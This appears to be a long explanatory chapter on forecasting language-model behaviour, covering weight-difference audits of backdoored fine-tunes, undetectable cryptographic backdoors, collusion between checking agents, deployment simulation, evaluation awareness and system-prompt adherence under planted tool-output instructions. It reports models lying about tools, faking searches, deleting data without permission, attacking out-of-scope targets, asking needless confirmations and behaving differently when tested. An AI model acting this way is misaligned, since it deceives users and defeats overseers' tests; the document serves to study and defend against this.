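A reader has much less to explain when a second set of weights is available for comparison. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. If $W$ is a table of weights before fine-tuning and $W'$ the same table afterward, the difference is

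$$\Delta W = W' - W$$

Subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including most of what the model knows about language and the world. The remainder can also be much simpler than either version. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, restricts the change, $\Delta W$, to the product of two thin tables. In the simplest case, each is a single list of numbers, $u$ or $v$, and $\Delta W = uv^\top$. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, 8,000 numbers then determine the change to all 16 million entries. Researchers can also produce thousands of such changes with known effects and use them to train another model to read weight changes. Producing thousands of complete language models for this purpose would be far too expensive.

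Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, did this with 4,760 changes. Each made a model bring up one topic, but only after a trigger containing a three-digit code. One changed model answered "Are LLMs smart?" normally, but compared language models to basketball stars if the message began with the right code. The researchers' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an *adapter*, a small extra set of weights that makes a changed model describe its change when asked what topic it was trained on.

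On 100 new changes, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma 3 4B, as scored by another language model. Without the adapter, answers to the same question averaged 1.21 and 1.12. When a second model guessed the topic from the changed Qwen3-4B's answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored only 1.38. The weights were therefore much more useful than the outputs, at least to a forecaster who didn't know the trigger. A forecaster who knew the trigger could do about as well by putting it in front of the 20 questions.

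The method also worked on a type of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible character at the start of the message, scoring 4.66. However, it did not generalize to a new type of behavior. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on news stories about a single event and trained another adapter to name the headline. With Qwen3-4B, that adapter scored 4.22 on its own task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. An auditor would have to know in advance what kind of change to look for, and would also need the original weights. A company that adapts a public model can easily supply those weights, but a developer that trains from scratch would have to disclose an earlier version of its model.

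With this method, the auditor still has to run the changed model, but only on a question about the model itself, not on the inputs whose results they want to forecast. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works mainly from the weights or from the activations the weights produce. Other tools compare those activations directly.

When Goel and colleagues trained the adapters to output the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, which is no better than guessing. The researchers compare this to a short program that scrambles its input and outputs "yes" only if the result matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can output "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be infeasible. Similarly, an auditor could learn from the adapter that a model has an unusual focus on basketball,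 but not when that focus will appear.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography provides proofs that some backdoors will defeat any practical inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that allows it to alter any application very slightly so that the network reverses its decision. They call the backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient test $D$ can distinguish the backdoored network $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained one $h$:

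$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \approx 0$$

"Efficient" refers to running in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The approximation sign means that the two sides differ by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that size.

Their first theorem covers auditors who can only query the network. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), then every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart whose networks no efficient auditor of this kind can tell apart from honestly trained ones.

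The second theorem applies even when auditors have all the weights and the training data. It concerns a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while the output layer is trained. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no polynomial-time inspection of the network will detect. The trainer can follow the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

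A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find a short step from one point to another. In November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, which raises the question of whether Goldwasser and colleagues can still assume that the problems they rely on are hard. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithm exploits structured lattices, whose algebraic properties make cryptography more efficient. Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption is about arbitrary integer lattices, which need not have that structure.

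CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, reports that the company found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and no better conventional attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. The title of Anthropic's paper, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, could suggest a wider result because it also mentions "integral lattices". Other findings in Anthropic's release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The assumption therefore appears to stand. Even an equally fast attack on unstructured lattices would not contradict it as stated, because the new algorithm's running time, $n^{O(\log n)}$ for a fixed number of structured components of size $n$, is not polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar theorem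 for another kind of one-layer network, and that theorem depends on a problem about random graphs instead of lattices.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for auditors who have the weights shows that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in every network. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, since a detector could still catch backdoors that were hidden less carefully. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, whose weights change throughout training, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

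A construction by Draguns and colleagues from 2024 does apply to language models. Kabra and colleagues describe its backdoors as *unelicitable*, meaning that no polynomial-time method can find an input that triggers them. This guarantee also assumes that nobody can efficiently break the underlying cryptography. An auditor might still notice unusual structure in the weights but have no way to learn what input it responds to. That would be a reason not to deploy the model, but it wouldn't help predict when the behavior will occur.

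An attacker needs more than bad training data to get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the responses in its training examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could repeat the training and obtain a working copy of that rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

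This is of limited help to an auditor, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone checking a new model usually has none. After an incident, though, a company could reconstruct a backdoor that strangers had planted through its training data. A regulator who distrusts the developer faces a harder problem, because the developer controls the weights and the random numbers used to produce them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover those random numbers too.

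### Programs that can be read

Weights are hard to read partly because training doesn't organize them for a reader. Programmers usually write code to be readable, and research on *open-source games* shows how much this can help someone predict what a program will do. In these games, each player submits a program that chooses its moves, and each program can read the other's code before play begins.

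The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. But a program that can read the other player's program can be written to cooperate only if the two are identical. If both players submit that program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other would then defect too.

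This only works if the players can understand what they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names. It still scored 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying mainly on informative names. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

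These scores also need a baseline, since always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%, and perhaps much more. Running the strategies, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to obtain the correct answers, would also have been more reliable than reading them. Reading becomes more useful when the question covers inputs that nobody has tried. A reader can tell from a line of code such as "if the opponent defected last time, defect" what the program will do after an enormous number of possible histories, but a table of weights has no such line. Short code can still be hard to understand, as the program with the scrambled input shows.

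Disclosed code can also go out of date. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents play repeatedly. Before each new game, an agent could see the program its opponent had used in the previous one, but the opponent was free to rewrite it. Some agents had instructions to deceive where that would help, including in how they presented their code. They tried to exploit their opponents more than other agents did, but didn't score substantially better.

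In practice, AI agents will rarely see each other's complete programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a belief $\mu$ about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. A program cooperates if the candidates it is willing to cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$, its level of caution. If those candidates have a total probability of 70%, a program with $\alpha = 0.5$ cooperates and one with $\alpha = 0.8$ defects.

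The researchers simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which the more successful ones became more common. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. With caution at 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection when transparency was 0.47 and in full cooperation when it was 0.48. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for full cooperation, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. A few matchups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If its answer differs from the one the researchers assumed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. More cooperation isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with agents that are supposed to check one another, and cooperation between such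 agents would be collusion.

The thresholds don't apply to language models, because programs of this size are very different from neural networks. One of the theorems applies more widely. Suppose that each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Then, if players don't randomize, disclosure leaves the stable outcomes the same as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example, because it leaves some inputs untried. An undetectable backdoor creates the same problem even when the weights are published, because the opponent could have the complete file and still be unable to tell which version it has.

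## Context: rerunning a model on the conversations it will meet

People can forecast a model's behavior without interpreting its weights by running it on a sample of contexts like those it will receive in use. To run it, they need either the weights or an interface that accepts queries. The sample is usually harder to get than this access, because before release nobody has the text that users and tools will give the model.

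Conversations with the previous model are the closest substitute for those a new model will meet. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well this substitute works by replaying old ChatGPT conversations with newer models and comparing the results with what those models did after release.

### Replaying old conversations

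The researchers pick a random user message from recent conversations and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user discussed a household budget with GPT-5.2 and then asked for the total, GPT-5.4 receives the same discussion and request and writes its own answer.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has cataloged. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 with fixed instructions) marks the replies in which it occurs, and the share marked is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The same grader then marks replies from real conversations with the released model to check the forecast.

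Williams and colleagues call this method *deployment simulation*. They used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviors. Eleven involve content OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The sample excludes business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

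The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. A user might have responded differently if the new model had written those too. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The method forecasts what the grader will flag, so the comparison after release can't reveal the grader's own errors. If the grader misses half of all invented search results in both the replays and real conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

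### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI's usual evidence comes from difficult prompts, collected from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%).

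The simulation seems better than the difficult prompts at predicting the direction of a change, but the comparison covers few cases, and the gap between 92% and 54% probably overstates its advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

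Simulation also forecasts how often a behavior will occur, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is easy to achieve, because some misbehaviors are a hundred times more common than others in every model. Any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will correlate strongly with the outcome. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

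The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
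| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Before they looked at the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than assuming no change. The results did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed counts, and by that measure the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average.

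They point out that the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence that it detects change. But the no-change assumption is bound to fail on behaviors that changed, so selecting them favors the simulation, and nobody can make that selection before release.

The overall result depends heavily on a few common behaviors. The simulation's loss on made-up facts almost exactly offsets its large advantage on lying about tools, and without made-up facts it would have come out ahead. It was ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin, until the researchers corrected GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. The forecasts in the table come from an improved version of the method, which the researchers completed after GPT-5.4's release but before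 seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, were also slightly worse on average than assuming no change.

The fairest reading is that, for an outside party, a list of the previous model's misbehavior rates is about as useful, on average, as a replay of hundreds of thousands of private conversations. This probably wouldn't hold for a model that differed more from its predecessor. Only a replay can reveal a behavior that the previous model did not have. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit later found it in replies from a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in those ChatGPT deployments, so the audit's ability to find others is mostly untested.

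### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay runs the model under unrealistic conditions, such as when a search tool returns different pages or the software processes the model's output differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had held with it.

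Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate of a behavior when model $X$ continues conversations collected from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for its real rate after release. The error of the forecast for GPT-5.4 is then a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The middle fraction measures the effect of changing from old to new conversations, with the same model and simulated environment. The last fraction isolates the effect of the environment by comparing simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation.

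Suppose a behavior occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in the forecast, 10 times when the model replays its own conversations, and 40 times in real use. The change in conversations doubled the forecast, and the environment cut it to a quarter of what it should have been. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast at half the real rate. A fairly accurate forecast can therefore contain two large errors, and fixing only one could make it worse.

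For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had been perfectly realistic. The change in conversations therefore accounts for at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the environment for at least a factor of eight. The environment's large effect makes sense because calculator hacking consists of misusing a browser. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from the version serving real users, and they have since replaced that software.

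OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. A developer can also check part of the environment before release by rerunning the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones. That check would miss problems that arise only because the new model uses its tools differently.

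The replayed conversations also need to be recent. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have been a better guide.

### Replaying the work of agents

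An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step often depends on files, websites and other programs, which may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file, for example, the simulator writes what the file might contain.

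The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Another model was given the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this environment, its rates of misaligned behavior were also close to those in real use.

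OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a more recent model. On 54,218 internal Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Both models ran in the same simulated environment, so a flaw that affected them equally would not change the comparison. The absolute rates are less certain. OpenAI published the card on the day it released Astra, before it could compare the forecast with actual use, and it warns that results from its own staff's tasks do not directly measure how the model will behave for customers.

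Nubank, a digital bank, also simulates deployments. Its developers test customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the component that reads tool calls. Any tool that could change something, such as an account, returns an invented response in the correct format. The tests therefore can't show how the bank's own systems will react or what damage an action might do.

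A model that works on a task for days can also reach situations that no earlier model's records contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Small-scale supervised use also provides realistic contexts, but by then the model is already acting on real systems.

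### What outsiders can do with public conversations

An auditor can often query a model, but developers keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of behavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The difference roughly measures how much the private contexts add. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

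*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. When rerun on WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the old conversations came from models that never did it. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An auditor could use them to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to check whether a developer had kept a rate below a promised limit.

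For six behaviors linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the method's errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviors. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and a few contain only a greeting, so they offer little opportunity for this kind of failure.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning trace either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on what the model was uncertain about, the error roughly tripled.

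These results may be somewhat better than a real outsider would get. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safeguards, as ChatGPT users would experience them, while someone using the programming interface might get a different configuration. They could also check their results against the real rates. When they replayed WildChat with 15 models from four companies, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody can tell whether either test predicts the other companies' real rates without having those rates.

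### Behaviors too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI estimates that its replays can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. More replays would lower this limit, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from each test.

Jones and colleagues estimate each input's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will show a given behavior when it receives that input. An ordinary test records only whether the behavior occurred, so it can miss large differences between inputs. The model may refuse two requests for poison gas instructions, even though one would succeed once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. If many inputs have small but not negligible probabilities, a larger deployment will probably include some inputs with much higher ones.

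To forecast how high they will go, the researchers look at the most dangerous inputs in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They convert it to a score, $\psi(n) = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$, which rises as the probability rises. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggest that for large $n$ the score often follows a straight line:

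$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger $n$. Undoing the conversion gives

$$Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

A straight line for the score means that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor every time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose, in a test of 1,000 inputs, one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, one input in 10,000 will reach $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 will reach $10^{-1.69}$, or about 2%. The worst input in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore elicit the behavior about once in every 50 attempts, although no input in the test did so more often than about once in 1,000.

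A deployment can also be risky without any single dangerous input. If 1,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one produces the behavior is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by adding the extrapolated probabilities to those they measured.

Their main experiment tested 2024 versions of Claude on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated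 the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact dangerous sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it. An outsider with only query access would usually have to send each input hundreds of times and count the harmful outputs. In a smaller experiment that used this kind of repeated sampling, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst input would succeed in more than half of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, is among the work on estimating the chance of a rare harmful output for a given input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such estimates in the extrapolation.

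Jones and colleagues tested the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and only with inputs of the same kind. People who want to misuse a model will adapt their requests to it, which changes the mix of inputs. A backdoor would also make the extrapolation fail. The elicitation probability may be practically zero on every input without the trigger, so a line fitted to those inputs would not predict what the model does when the trigger appears.

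### When a model recognizes a test

Developers often write scenarios to test for rare or dangerous behavior, since ordinary conversations seldom provide an opportunity for it. These scenarios can contain clues that they are tests. If a model recognizes that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently as a result, the test results will mispredict its behavior in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test scenarios but only 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 1.8% of the test scenarios and 4.8% of the real conversations. A larger test of the same kind would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.8%.

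Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify records as tests or real use, searched GPT-5.2's reasoning traces for remarks about alignment tests, and searched the traces for thoughts about graders or oversight, which they call *metagaming*.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Record classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
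| Trace mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Trace shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations contain fewer of these clues. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of replays as tests. On the other two measures, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

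A high rate of recognition doesn't prove that the model behaved differently because of it. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Such awareness could also make a model behave worse, if it takes risks because it believes that nothing is real. Astra's system card describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced Astra's actions, so it could not tell how well the result predicts behavior on real systems.

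Models may still recognize some replays as tests. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may reflect how readily each model comments on being tested. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that tool errors and other surprises prompt such comments in both real and simulated runs. A poorly simulated tool could therefore distort a forecast directly and also alert the model to the test.

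OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better results by removing every task in which either model's trace showed it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This supports the comparison, but the check could not rule out awareness that the models didn't write down. Apollo Research, a company that tested Astra for deception before release, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of the runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

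## System prompts

Most of a future conversation is unknown, but the developer or operator writes the system prompt in advance and may use the same text in millions of conversations. A forecaster who has the prompt therefore knows how all of those contexts begin. How much this helps depends on whether the model follows the prompt and whether the disclosed text is the one in use.

A model gives its system prompt more weight than the user's messages only because it was trained to. Markers separate the two, but the model processes both as tokens in the same context, and nothing in the software forces it to obey the system prompt. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a public rulebook called the Model Spec. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Model Spec ranks OpenAI's fundamental rules first, followed by system messages, developer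 instructions, and user instructions.

A simplified example shows why a system prompt doesn't guarantee what a model will do. Suppose a tutoring chatbot can either give a student the answer, which scores 2, or withhold it, which scores 1. At a temperature of 1, it withholds the answer 27% of the time. If a system prompt against giving answers adds 3 to the score for withholding, the rate rises to 88%. If the student then pleads about a deadline, adding 2 to the score for giving the answer, the rate drops to 50%.

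*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight.

### What companies publish

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, published the system prompts of their deployed models. It found no such disclosure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Several of these seven publish weights, but the weights don't include the system prompt that the company's own app adds.

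Anthropic has published some of the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, according to its *System prompts*. Chats with web search turned on use other versions, which Anthropic keeps private. The published text also leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools, according to the institute.

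xAI keeps a public repository of prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the Grok bot that replies to users on X, the social network. The repository also includes text that xAI inserts ahead of requests from developers who use Grok through its programming interface. When the institute checked, xAI had last updated the repository in December 2025.

Neither company's disclosures cover the prompts that business customers write. If a bank builds a customer-service agent on Claude, the bank supplies the system prompt, and Anthropic's published one doesn't apply. Apps may also insert text that differs from user to user, such as notes saved from earlier chats.

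Regulators may receive more than the public does. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes the system prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

### How reliably models follow their prompts

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user's request. In one type of conflict, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks the model to say it. On average, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average success rate was 96.6%, so most of the failures came from the conflicts.

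The wording of the prompt also mattered, but much more for some models than for others. The first two columns of the table compare a plainly stated rule with a firmer version that adds an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. The last two columns come from a separate test in which a tool, such as an email reader, returned text with an unauthorized instruction planted in it. They show how often models resisted that instruction with and without a detailed warning in the system prompt.

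| Model | Plain rule | Firmer rule | Planted instruction, no warning | Planted instruction, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

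The same warning greatly changed Grok's behavior but had no effect on Qwen's. A reader therefore can't predict how a model will respond to a prompt without a record of how that model responds to instructions.

Models did not always follow simple rules reliably. They obeyed a ban on all tools in only 53.2% of tests, compared with 89.5% for a ban on a single tool and 97.1% for a rule limiting them to certain topics.

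Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) evaluated 16 models that process images as well as text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best overall adherence score, at 36.2%. McCauley and colleagues used different tasks and scoring, so the two results don't conflict, but they mean that no single number describes how reliably GPT-5.4 follows a system prompt.

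Prompts can have effects that are not apparent from their text. In the same image benchmark, adding a system message lowered every model's accuracy on the underlying task, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 83.1 to 52.4. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that prompts assigning a persona could reduce reliability by up to 8.2%. One of those personas clearly made Qwen3-8B less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt that explicitly encouraged the model to follow instructions better did not improve reliability.

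### Many rules and long conversations

A longer system prompt gives a model more rules to break. If it follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and failures are independent, it will follow all of them in 67% of its replies.

Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models obeyed rules taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns, in simulated conversations with 50 user messages each. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the researchers added the rules one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost no more than 12% with one rule but 25% with three.

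These rules came from the user, so the figures may not carry over exactly to system prompts. When a new rule replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, which suggests that much of the decline comes from how far back the instruction is. A system prompt stays at the start of the context, so it gets further away with every message unless the software repeats it.

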